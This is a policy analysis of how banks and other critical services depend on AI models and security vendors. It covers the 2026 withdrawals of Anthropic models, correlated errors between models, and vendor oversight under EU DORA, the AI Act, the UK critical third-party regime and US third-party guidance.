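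The IMF note and the ESRB both use "concentration" for two different problems. The first is that many banks run the same operating systems and open-source code, so a single flaw found by a model could expose them all. The second is that many banks may depend on the same few AI developers. Adrian and colleagues put more weight on the first problem, where their case is stronger because shared software is already everywhere. They concede that regulators still lack standard measures for the second. US regulators evidently lacked complete information about banks' use of AI, since in October 2026 they were asking banks whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

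The ESRB wants the EU to have better access to new frontier models and to depend less on foreign developers, but these aims conflict in the short run. A European bank that gets Mythos can find flaws in its own systems sooner, but it also has more to lose from the next US export order. The warning doesn't quantify either risk, and the ESRB says its scenarios don't imply any likelihood, so they can't show how far the EU should pursue either aim.

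### The Pentagon excludes Anthropic

The other withdrawal began with a contract dispute. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The government's response came in stages:

1. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.
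2. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
3. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That made the deadline 2 September.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that the government's February and March actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access its models once the Pentagon has installed them. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier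 than any other "black box" AI model.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat Claude as a security risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the ruling covers the military's own use of Claude and contractors' work for the Pentagon. The ruling does not revive the wider bans that Lin struck down.

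On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

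No public account seems to identify an agency that lost fraud scoring or threat monitoring because of the designation. Some security work may have suffered without public notice, since Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and much of that would be classified. Contractors also supplied the government with products that contained Claude, so a company might have had to identify which of its products used the model before it could comply.

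The two withdrawals differed in ways that matter to a customer:

| | Pentagon designation | June export order |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | At first all federal agencies and many contractors, later only the Pentagon and contractors' work for it | Every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Time to switch | Up to 180 days at the Pentagon | None |
| What remained available | Other developers' models | Anthropic's other models and other developers' models |
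| Known effect on security work | None reported | Delayed searches for flaws and tests of defences |

Customers could not have predicted the loss in either case by testing the model. A bank that had found Mythos accurate and reliable on 11 June would still have lost access to it on 12 June. But the bank could have checked whether it was able to keep operating without the model.

### A second developer

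Buying from two developers helps with outages and withdrawals, as long as the second product runs on a different model and the customer has already connected it. In June, a security team that could switch to OpenAI's models would have had little trouble with routine work.

For a bank outside the US, this protection is weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A model the bank downloads and runs on its own computers would be safer in this respect, because no developer can switch it off. But many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and US regulators are asking banks about Chinese technology too.

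A second model might also catch attacks that the first one misses. Whether it does depends on how alike their mistakes are.

### Why everyone may choose the same model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) shows that organisations can end up worse off by all choosing the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each had before. Monoculture here means many decision-makers relying on one system. The harm can occur even if the algorithm doesn't crash and nobody attacks it.

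In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own staff or a more accurate shared algorithm. One firm, chosen at random, hires the top applicant on its list. The other then hires the highest-ranked applicant left on its own list.

Suppose a firm is choosing among three applicants worth 100, 50 and 0 to it. Its staff rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and an algorithm does so 60% of the time. To calculate the average value of a hire, we assume that each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's relative likelihood by 0.5 for the staff and 0.46 for the algorithm.

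| Who uses the algorithm | Average value to a firm using its staff | Average value to a firm using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 62.1 | – |
| One firm | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| Both firms | – | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. It gets 63.8 instead of 62.1 if the other firm uses its staff, and 61.8 instead of 61.4 if the other uses the algorithm. So both adopt it and end up with 61.8, less than the 62.1 they had when both used their staff. With a shared ranking, the second firm has to take the next name on a list that may already have been wrong, instead of getting a fresh opinion on the remaining applicants. The loss in this example is tiny, and a much more accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off.

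The result does not apply directly to security, because only one firm can hire the best applicant, whereas several hospitals can block the same attack. Without that competition, a more accurate shared model always reduces the average number of missed attacks.

The gap between private and collective interests does carry over. A hospital choosing a model compares accuracy and price. If the hospital fails on the same day as its neighbours, some of the harm falls on patients with nowhere else to go, and the hospital has little reason to consider that when it signs a contract. Hospitals could therefore each make a sensible choice and together end up more exposed than they would like. A regulator would be better placed to weigh the shared risk, though whether regulators have the power to supervise model developers directly is a separate question.

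### How often models make the same mistake

Two products from different developers would still fail together if their models made the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether models make the same mistakes by comparing more than 350 of them. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and a task screening job applicants' CVs.

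On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had four options, three of them wrong, so models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, the basic design of the network. It was also higher between larger and more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A bank that wanted two excellent models would therefore be choosing from the models whose mistakes were most alike.

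One-third is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even strangers fall for the same trick questions. Errors in the questions themselves may also account for some of the agreement. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the widely used exam behind that leaderboard, contain errors. When the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake. This affects the most accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes.

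Still, it probably does not explain the whole pattern. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a different measure, which adjusts for each model's accuracy, and also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Both studies cover models that are now well behind the frontier, so today's figures could be higher or lower.

### From exam questions to attacks

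The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to alerts. An exam question has several wrong answers, but a model that sorts alerts can miss an attack only by calling it harmless, so two models that miss the same attack always give the same wrong answer. A bank needs to know how often the second model misses an attack that the first has missed.

Let p be the chance that each model misses an attack and r the correlation between their misses. Then

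chance that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p).

If each model misses 2% of attacks, the results are:

| Correlation between misses (r) | Both models miss | Reduction compared with one model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.04% | 50 times |
| 0.3 | 0.63% | 3.2 times |
| 0.6 | 1.2% | 1.6 times |
| 1 (identical) | 2% | None |

Even at r = 0.3, a second model would remove about two-thirds of the misses, which could well be worth paying for. This reduction is far smaller than the fiftyfold improvement a buyer might expect from multiplying 2% by 2%. If the bank investigated every alarm from either model, it would also have more false alarms, up to twice as many if the two models never flagged the same harmless event.

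Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding a second language model. Fixed rules, a conventional fraud model and an analyst who reviews a random sample of closed alerts all have weaknesses, but they are less likely than a second language model to have the same weaknesses as the first. In Project Hertha, banks did best when they combined the payment system's score with their own model, which had different information about the same payments.

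No published experiment seems to measure whether frontier models miss the same things in security work, such as sorting alerts or finding flaws in the same code. Benchmarks like the AI Security Institute's simulated attack report how far each model gets but don't compare what the models overlook.

A large bank or security vendor could test without much difficulty whether two models miss the same attacks. It could give both models the same 2,000 past alerts from confirmed attacks and count the ones that both dismissed. If each model missed 2%, or 40 alerts, independent models would share about one miss, while models whose misses had a correlation of 0.3 would share about 13. The attacks would have to be more recent than both models' training, since the models could otherwise recognise cases from their training data.

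## The European Union: direct oversight of vendors, and what the AI Act leaves out

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets EU financial regulators inspect some of the companies that supply banks with technology, instead of relying on each bank's own checks. In November 2025, regulators chose the first 19 companies. The list includes no specialist in fraud scoring or endpoint security and no dedicated AI developer. The EU's AI Act adds little oversight of these vendors because it leaves most fraud detection and cybersecurity software out of its high-risk category.

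### From a bank's register to the list

The text of DORA, published on EUR-Lex, sets out how a vendor gets onto the list:

1. Each financial firm keeps a register of all its contracts for technology services and marks those that support a critical or important function, such as processing payments.
2. Supervisors collect the registers. The first round took place in April and May 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*.
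3. The three European Supervisory Authorities use the registers to assess providers against four criteria.
4. They notify the providers that seem critical, which then have six weeks to respond.
5. They publish the list and update it every year. One of the three authorities becomes each provider's Lead Overseer, depending on which kind of financial firm accounts for most of the assets among its customers.

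A provider must meet all four criteria. A large failure at the provider would have to threaten financial services across the system, and systemically important institutions would have to rely on its services. The provider must also support firms' critical or important functions, directly or through subcontracting. Finally, it must be hard to replace, either because there are few real alternatives or because switching would be slow, expensive or risky.

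The registers probably show how many firms use a particular vendor, which surveys of the financial sector do not. Fraud-scoring vendors would take some work to count because the standard template has a category for security services but none for fraud scoring. One bank might record it as data analysis and another as cloud software. The authorities could instead search for vendors by name. So far they have published the names of the 19 providers but not how many firms depend on each.

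### What an overseer can do

A Lead Overseer can demand documents, open investigations and inspect a provider's premises. It can issue recommendations, for instance on how the provider rolls out patches and updates, or on contract terms that could create a single point of failure. It can later require the provider to report what it has done in response.

A provider that refuses to hand over information, admit inspectors or file that report faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €1 million a day, or about €182 million in total, roughly 0.5% of that annual turnover.

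The penalties do not apply to the recommendations. A provider that rejects one has to explain why, and the authorities can then make the refusal public, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA*. As a last resort, they can make financial firms suspend the service or end their contracts. They seem unlikely to do this to a large cloud provider, because forcing hundreds of banks to leave at once would cause the kind of disruption DORA is meant to prevent. The threat would be more believable against a smaller vendor with several competitors.

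The overseers also have few staff. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers* puts the three authorities' team at about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two per provider. National authorities add experts to the examination teams, including two full-time specialists from Spain's central bank. More than 50 authorities from 27 countries take part in the oversight.

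Oversight is also limited because many of the largest vendors are American. A designated provider from outside the EU must have an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms have to stop using it. But an overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the other country's authority doesn't object. In *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported that risk managers doubted how far the authorities could control US cloud companies.

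### What financial firms still have to do

Direct oversight does not replace a bank's own checks. Before signing a contract for a critical function, a bank has to consider whether the vendor would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on the same vendor, or a closely connected one, for other critical functions. The contract must then give the bank:

- precise performance targets, so that it can tell when the service falls short;
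- unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the vendor, although the two can agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights;
- the vendor's help when an incident affects the service;
- a transition period at the end, during which the vendor keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere.

The bank also needs a tested exit plan that names alternatives and covers both vendor failure and declining service quality. The plan should anticipate events like Anthropic's sudden shutdown of two models in June 2026 under a US government order, since an EU overseer could not have reversed that order. A contractual transition period would not have helped much, because Anthropic had to comply immediately.

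A small bank is unlikely to be able to audit a large security vendor well on its own. DORA therefore provides for a pool of auditors, and the detailed rules on contracts let several customers audit a vendor together. Suppose 200 banks each spend five days auditing the same vendor. The vendor has to host 1,000 days of visits, and most of the auditors probably ask the same questions. A single joint audit of 50 days could be much more thorough and would take the equivalent of a quarter of a day per bank. But all 200 banks would rely on the same auditors, so every bank would miss anything those auditors overlooked.

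Designation could make audits harder to get. Morgan Lewis expects some designated providers to argue that direct oversight should be enough to reassure their customers. Banks have reason to be wary of that argument, because the overseer examines how the provider manages risk in general, while a bank needs to know whether the service works with its own systems and customers.

### The 19 providers

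The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) gives only names, in alphabetical order. Sorted by main business, they fall into roughly five groups, though several companies could go in more than one:

| Main business | Designated providers |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
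| Telecoms and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services (FIS), LSEG Data and Risk |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |

Some of these companies sell security products alongside their main business. Microsoft sells Defender, while Orange and Deutsche Telekom monitor customers' networks for attacks. LSEG, the owner of the London Stock Exchange, sells databases for screening customers against sanctions lists. Capgemini is the reserve supplier of fraud detection for the digital euro. An overseer can examine these products, especially where they support a critical function.

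Direct oversight therefore covers some vendors but not their competitors. Microsoft and CrowdStrike both sell endpoint sensors to banks, but only Microsoft is covered. Among developers of AI models, Google is covered, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not. However, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, are covered.

A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?* points out that neither CrowdStrike nor Cloudflare is on the list, even though both had outages that disrupted banks or trading platforms. Cloudflare's bot filter failed on 18 November 2025, the day the authorities published the list. A second, shorter outage in early December affected about a quarter of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

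The annual update is due, but no revised list appears to have come out in 2026. A report from 3 December still referred to the original 19.

### Why security vendors and AI developers are missing

The authorities have not explained why they left any company out, but the criteria suggest several reasons.

CrowdStrike may have seemed replaceable because it has several large competitors, although DORA also counts the difficulty of switching providers, which is considerable for an endpoint sensor. The stronger reason may be how banks fill in their registers. A bank could mark its payment software as supporting a critical function but treat the sensor on the same server as general office security. If enough banks did this, CrowdStrike would look less important in the registers than it proved to be in July 2024.

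Visa and Mastercard are probably exempt. DORA excludes companies that central banks already oversee as part of their responsibility for payment systems, and euro-area central banks oversee the big card networks. The same exemption probably explains the absence of SWIFT, the bank messaging network, which A-Team Insight also lists as missing. Central-bank oversight may be thorough, but its main purpose is to keep payments safe and running smoothly.

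Financial firms that supply technology to other financial firms are exempt too. The exemption could cover PayPal, which has a banking licence in Luxembourg. In any case, the registers list only a bank's own suppliers, so they would not have recorded the German banks' dependence on PayPal's filter.

Specialist fraud vendors such as Feedzai and NICE Actimize may have too few large customers in the EU to meet every criterion. DORA also gives weight to customers' total assets, and these vendors' customers may be too small.

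Timing also matters for AI developers, because the banks filed their first registers about a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. Many banks also use AI models through another company's product. DORA counts this indirect reliance only if the registers trace it to the developer.

### Talks with AI developers

In April 2026, Verena Ross, then chair of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), declined to say whether the authorities might add AI providers to the list. She said supervisors needed more expertise to oversee the companies already on it, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe's Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026).

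Officials were more forthcoming at a conference in Paris on 2 December, where they said dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable, and the officials designated no companies that day. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise describes DORA as a law that could "eventually reach" such companies.

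Any provider can apply for designation under DORA instead of waiting to be chosen, and the authorities must decide within six months. An AI developer might apply because a bank's risk department would probably find an overseen supplier easier to approve. No developer seems to have announced an application.

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) have asked designated providers how they are responding to frontier models. The ESAs announced this work in July in *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026), which backed the ESRB's formal warning. At the end of that month, their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) reported that the questions covered the risks providers had found, the protections they had added and how they were using the new models. The ESAs have begun adding AI risks to their examination methods and expect to cover them in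 their 2027 examinations.

They have not published the providers' answers. The questions also seem to be mostly about attackers who use frontier models, an urgent problem but a different one from a bank's own dependence on such a model. The July statement does tell banks to review their limits on risk from their own use of the models, and it suggests that they plan for several systems failing together. It also suggests pairing faster automatic patches with testing and a way to undo a bad one, which reflects the lesson of the CrowdStrike update. The list of suggested actions adds no new requirements.

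### Two exclusions in the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. This information would be very useful to a bank comparing fraud vendors, but the Act will rarely require those vendors to provide it.

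Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One is assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The exception matters mainly in screening loan applications, where a fraud check and a credit check can look similar. A fraud score for a card payment does not measure creditworthiness, so it would probably fall outside this entry even without the exception.

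According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the AI Act's articles, credit scoring is high-risk because it can decide whether people get loans, housing, electricity or a phone contract, and can repeat old patterns of discrimination. The recitals also state that systems for detecting fraud in financial services, where EU law provides for them, should not count as high-risk, but they do not really explain why. EU payments law already requires banks to monitor transactions for fraud, so lawmakers may have wanted to avoid burdening the systems that do this.

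That argument is reasonable, but a false alarm can also cut someone off from essential services. Someone whose bank wrongly blocks their account for fraud may be unable to pay the rent, much like someone whose loan application is rejected.

The second exclusion concerns critical infrastructure. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to a recital, components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes" do not qualify, because a safety component directly protects the physical infrastructure or people's health and safety. Its examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

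The exclusion arguably does not cover a product that a water company uses to detect both intruders and dangerous changes in pressure, because the product's purpose is not "solely" cybersecurity. The reasoning behind the exclusion also depends on security software and safety equipment being easy to separate. In July 2024, security software stopped computers in hospitals, which shows that its failure can affect people's safety. The Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, includes components whose failure endangers people, but a court would probably give more weight to the recital's specific wording.

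Annex III also covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and this entry has no exception for fraud. If an EU agency used AI to choose whose payments to stop, as California used Pondera, the system would probably be high-risk. The vendor would then have to state the system's accuracy, which California's agency had not measured for Pondera. But a system that only applies rules written by people might not count as AI under the Act, and much of the California screen seems to have worked that way.

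That protection will come later than planned. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks welcomed the delay. It changes little for fraud scoring and threat monitoring, because most of these systems would not have been classified as high-risk anyway.

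High-risk status would not have required an outside examination of every fraud vendor either, because for most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. A bank would have gained a published accuracy figure and some legal protection if the figure was false, but probably not an independent test.

### The duties that remain

Some parts of the AI Act apply whatever the risk category. A bank that uses a chatbot to ask a customer about a blocked payment has to make clear that the customer is talking to a machine. The Act also bans using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime, so a model that scored people as likely fraudsters on that basis alone could be illegal. The ban should not apply to a model that scores transactions.

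Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to Anthropic and OpenAI even when another company builds their models into a security product. But the duties concern large-scale harm that a model might cause, so a hospital would learn little from them about how many attacks a model misses in the hospital's alerts.

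EU data protection law can matter more to a person whose payment is refused, because it restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a fraud vendor whose customers block every payment above a certain score.

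Outside finance, the main law is NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity in sectors including energy, transport, health, water and public administration. It requires organisations to manage cyber risks, including those from their direct suppliers, and to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Financial firms follow DORA instead on most matters.

NIS2 also reaches some security vendors directly, because it covers companies that manage security for others. If CrowdStrike's own staff monitor a hospital's computers, that service falls under NIS2, and a national authority can inspect it. Selling the hospital a sensor that the hospital runs itself does not automatically bring the vendor under NIS2. Unlike DORA, NIS2 does not require hospitals to file registers of their contracts, so it cannot be used to count how many hospitals depend on one vendor.

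The Cyber Resilience Act covers the products themselves. From 11 December 2027, software sold in the EU will have to meet basic security standards, and makers will have to fix flaws for as long as the software is expected to be in use, normally at least five years. Antivirus software and platforms that collect security alerts face stricter checks than ordinary software, and an outside body must assess products that detect or block network intrusions. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents within 24 hours.

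The Act requires makers to let users postpone security updates, but this might not have helped in July 2024. The requirement concerns updates that fix flaws in the product. CrowdStrike's file contained new rules for spotting attackers, and a vendor could argue that adding such rules doesn't fix a flaw.

Put together, the laws treat similar products quite differently:

| Product | Vendor under direct DORA oversight | High-risk under the AI Act | Covered by the Cyber Resilience Act |
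|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's endpoint sensor | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft's Defender | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visa's fraud score | No, probably exempt | No | Probably not, as an online service |
| Anthropic's Claude, used to sort alerts | No | No, but it has duties as a general-purpose model | Probably not, as an online service |
| AI that decides which benefit payments to stop | No | Probably, from December 2027 | Depends on how the vendor supplies it |

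### Resilience and accuracy

The European Supervisory Authorities call DORA and the AI Act "a solid foundation" for handling the risks from frontier models. That confidence in DORA is partly justified for outages and bad updates. If CrowdStrike had been under direct oversight in early 2024, an examiner could have asked how it released new rules, and the overseer could have recommended a staged rollout before the July update.

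DORA is much weaker on missed attacks and missed fraud. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) say their task is to check that providers manage risk well enough to keep their services resilient. EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, the official summary of the law, says that firms must withstand, respond to and recover from disruption. A fraud filter could easily pass such an examination if it never went down and survived every simulated attack, even if it missed a new kind of fraud at every bank.

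DORA would allow an overseer to go further, because the overseer has to assess the "quality" of a provider's services as well as their security and availability. A fraud score that misses a lot of fraud is arguably of poor quality. DORA also requires contracts to include performance targets but doesn't say what they should measure, so a bank could, for example, ask a vendor to rank at least 80% of confirmed frauds among the riskiest 1% of payments. Vendors would probably resist, because the result depends partly on how well the bank investigates and reports fraud. There seems to be no public sign that overseers or banks use DORA in these ways.

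The authorities have good reason to hesitate. To test a fraud model, an examiner needs recent transactions, confirmed frauds and enough expertise to judge the result. A team of about 30 people already has 19 very large companies to examine. An official pass mark could also push every bank towards the same approved vendor.

The authorities could start with information that supervisors already collect. EU payment firms regularly report their fraud losses, and the DORA registers show which companies supply them. Supervisors could match the two to see whether one vendor's customers lose more to fraud than similar banks do. The comparison would be rough, since banks differ in their customers and in how many payments they are willing to block. It would work best for detecting sudden changes. If losses rose in the same month at 40 banks with the same vendor and stayed flat elsewhere, supervisors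 would have good reason to ask that vendor what its model had missed.

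## The United Kingdom and the United States: two other ways to reach vendors

Like the EU, the UK now oversees some technology suppliers directly, but it has designated only four, all of them large cloud companies. US regulators work mainly through banks, which are responsible for their vendors, although regulators can also examine many vendors without designating them first. The US also has guidance on checking whether a vendor's model is accurate, but banks do not have to follow it.

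### The UK's first four critical third parties

Parliament created the UK regime in 2023. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no companies for the next eighteen months, because the Treasury had not designated any. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the first designations came into force on 13 July 2026. They cover the European or UK arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. All four groups are also under direct EU oversight through DORA, so the UK regime does not yet cover any additional vendors.

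The Treasury decides which companies to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation, though the FCA notes that the Treasury can act without one. A company qualifies if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Three regulators then write the rules and oversee the company together: the Bank of England, the FCA, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers.

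The UK regime could reach a fraud-scoring vendor. It covers any kind of service, whereas DORA covers only technology, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). But the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the Treasury has told Parliament it intends to designate "only a small number" of providers. A specialist with 30 UK bank customers is unlikely to be designated soon.

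Even at a designated company, the regulators concentrate on the services that matter to the whole financial system. They could examine Microsoft's cloud closely but pay little attention to its endpoint sensor, Defender, unless they decided that a Defender failure could threaten that system.

### What a designated company has to do

The regulators' rules of November 2024 set these main duties:

| Duty | When |
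|---|---|
| Interim self-assessment of how well the company meets the rules | Within three months, so by 13 October 2026 for the first four |
| Full self-assessment | Every year |
| Map of the people, technology and suppliers behind each systemic service | Within 12 months |
| Scenario tests of whether services can continue through a severe disruption | Regularly |
| Exercise of the incident plan with a sample of customers | At least every two years |
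| Incident reports to regulators and affected customers | First report as soon as practicable, then updates and a final report |
| Review by a skilled person, an outside expert | When a regulator orders one |

In a scenario test, the company assumes a severe but plausible event, such as the loss of a data centre, and checks whether it can restore the service before the disruption becomes intolerable. A faulty update sent to every customer would make a good scenario. The rules also cover how companies manage changes to their systems, so a regulator could ask about staged rollouts before an update failed.

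Like DORA's examinations, these tests would be unlikely to reveal a blind spot, which causes no disruption to recover from.

If a company breaks the rules, the regulators can criticise it publicly, attach conditions to its services or stop it from supplying financial firms, but they cannot fine it. As under DORA, a ban on a large cloud company seems unlikely, so public criticism is the sanction regulators can most readily use.

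A designation is also not an endorsement that customers can rely on. In the letter that HSF Kramer quotes, the Treasury wrote that its decision to designate a company says nothing about how good, secure or reliable that company's services are. Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failure.

### Pressure to designate AI developers

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. It also asked the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. A cloud outage that affected many financial firms in October 2025 had strengthened the case for acting.

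The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of 2026, and it made them sooner. It has designated the cloud providers but no company that mainly develops AI models. But Google and Microsoft sell access to such models, so the regulators may see some of the banks' dependence on AI through them. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the designations and said there "may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms.

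The Bank and the FCA do not appear to have published results from an AI stress test. The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models would be a useful starting point for one. The regulators could ask every large bank which of its services would degrade if a given developer's models were unavailable for a week, then add up the answers for each developer.

Better data should arrive in 2027. From 18 March that year, UK firms covered by new reporting rules must keep registers of their material third-party arrangements and submit them annually. According to the Morrison Foerster summary, the FCA expects to use the registers to find candidates for designation. If enough firms list the same fraud vendor, regulators could discover a shared dependence that no survey has measured. As with DORA's registers, this will work only if banks class fraud scoring and endpoint sensors as material.

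The Mills Review, carried out independently for the FCA, predicts that much of the critical infrastructure of financial services will run on AI by 2030. This is only a forecast, but it gives regulators reason to decide soon how to treat AI developers.

### The bank answers for its vendors

A US bank remains responsible when a vendor does regulated work on its behalf. The main federal supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Their joint 2023 guidance covers every stage of a bank's relationship with a vendor, from choosing the vendor to ending the contract.

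Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, a relationship can exist without a contract or payment. A US bank that depended on PayPal's fraud filter, as the German banks did, might therefore have had to consider that dependence, though an examiner could disagree that incoming debits amount to a business relationship.

On 11 September 2026, the three agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed replacing the 2023 guidance with something looser. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the main changes:

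- Banks would no longer have to identify vendors that support "critical activities". They would look instead at how likely and how large the harm from each relationship is.
- Examiners would give weight to a bank's reasonable judgement about its own risks.
- An inventory of vendors "may be useful", but a bank could leave out relationships that pose little risk.
- A bank could accept a vendor that does not permit on-site visits or share some information, if other factors made up for it.
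- Banks could rely more on joint arrangements, such as a consortium that assesses vendors for its members.

The agencies reasonably complain that, under the old approach, a small bank can spend weeks filling in questionnaires about vendors that could hardly hurt it, time better spent on the few that could. A fraud-scoring vendor would probably still stay in most inventories, because the examples of what a bank might leave out are services such as clerical work and legal advice.

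The definition of a higher-risk relationship is more worrying because it considers each bank separately and misses the risk of many banks being disrupted at once. It covers relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or materially harm the bank's own finances. If 500 banks would each lose a day's business when a sensor failed, each might reasonably judge that it could absorb the loss, even though all 500 could close on the same day.

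PYMNTS's *Regulators Extend Comment Window for Bank Partner Guidance* (2026) reported that the agencies have extended the public comment period by a month, to mid-December. The 2023 guidance stands until they finish the new version, and neither is binding.

### Examinations that few people can read

US regulators can also examine vendors' work for banks directly. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine certain services that a company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises. The OCC reminded vendors of this in a recent request for comments, according to Hudson Cook's *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks’ Engagement*.

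This power can cover smaller vendors than the EU and UK lists do, because regulators don't have to show that a vendor's failure would threaten the whole financial system. *Risk-Based Supervision*, a page from the agencies' examination handbook archived in 2013, includes companies that manage security for banks among those that examiners may visit. It is less clear whether a company that only sells a sensor for the bank to run performs a service under the Act.

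Regulators keep the reports from these examinations confidential and do not publish the ratings. A bank that was already a vendor's customer at the time of the examination can generally obtain the report but must also keep it confidential. A bank choosing between two new vendors can't use the reports to compare them, although that is when they would be most useful.

Publishing a report on a vendor's weaknesses would help attackers, and publishing a poor rating could make customers leave in a rush. Publishing only a list of the vendors examined, with the date and scope of each examination, would carry less risk and would show banks which vendors nobody had examined.

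The rules on confidentiality may loosen. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) describes an FDIC proposal to let people disclose some confidential information without asking first, and the OCC has published its own proposal. Neither proposal seems intended to give the public access to vendor examinations.

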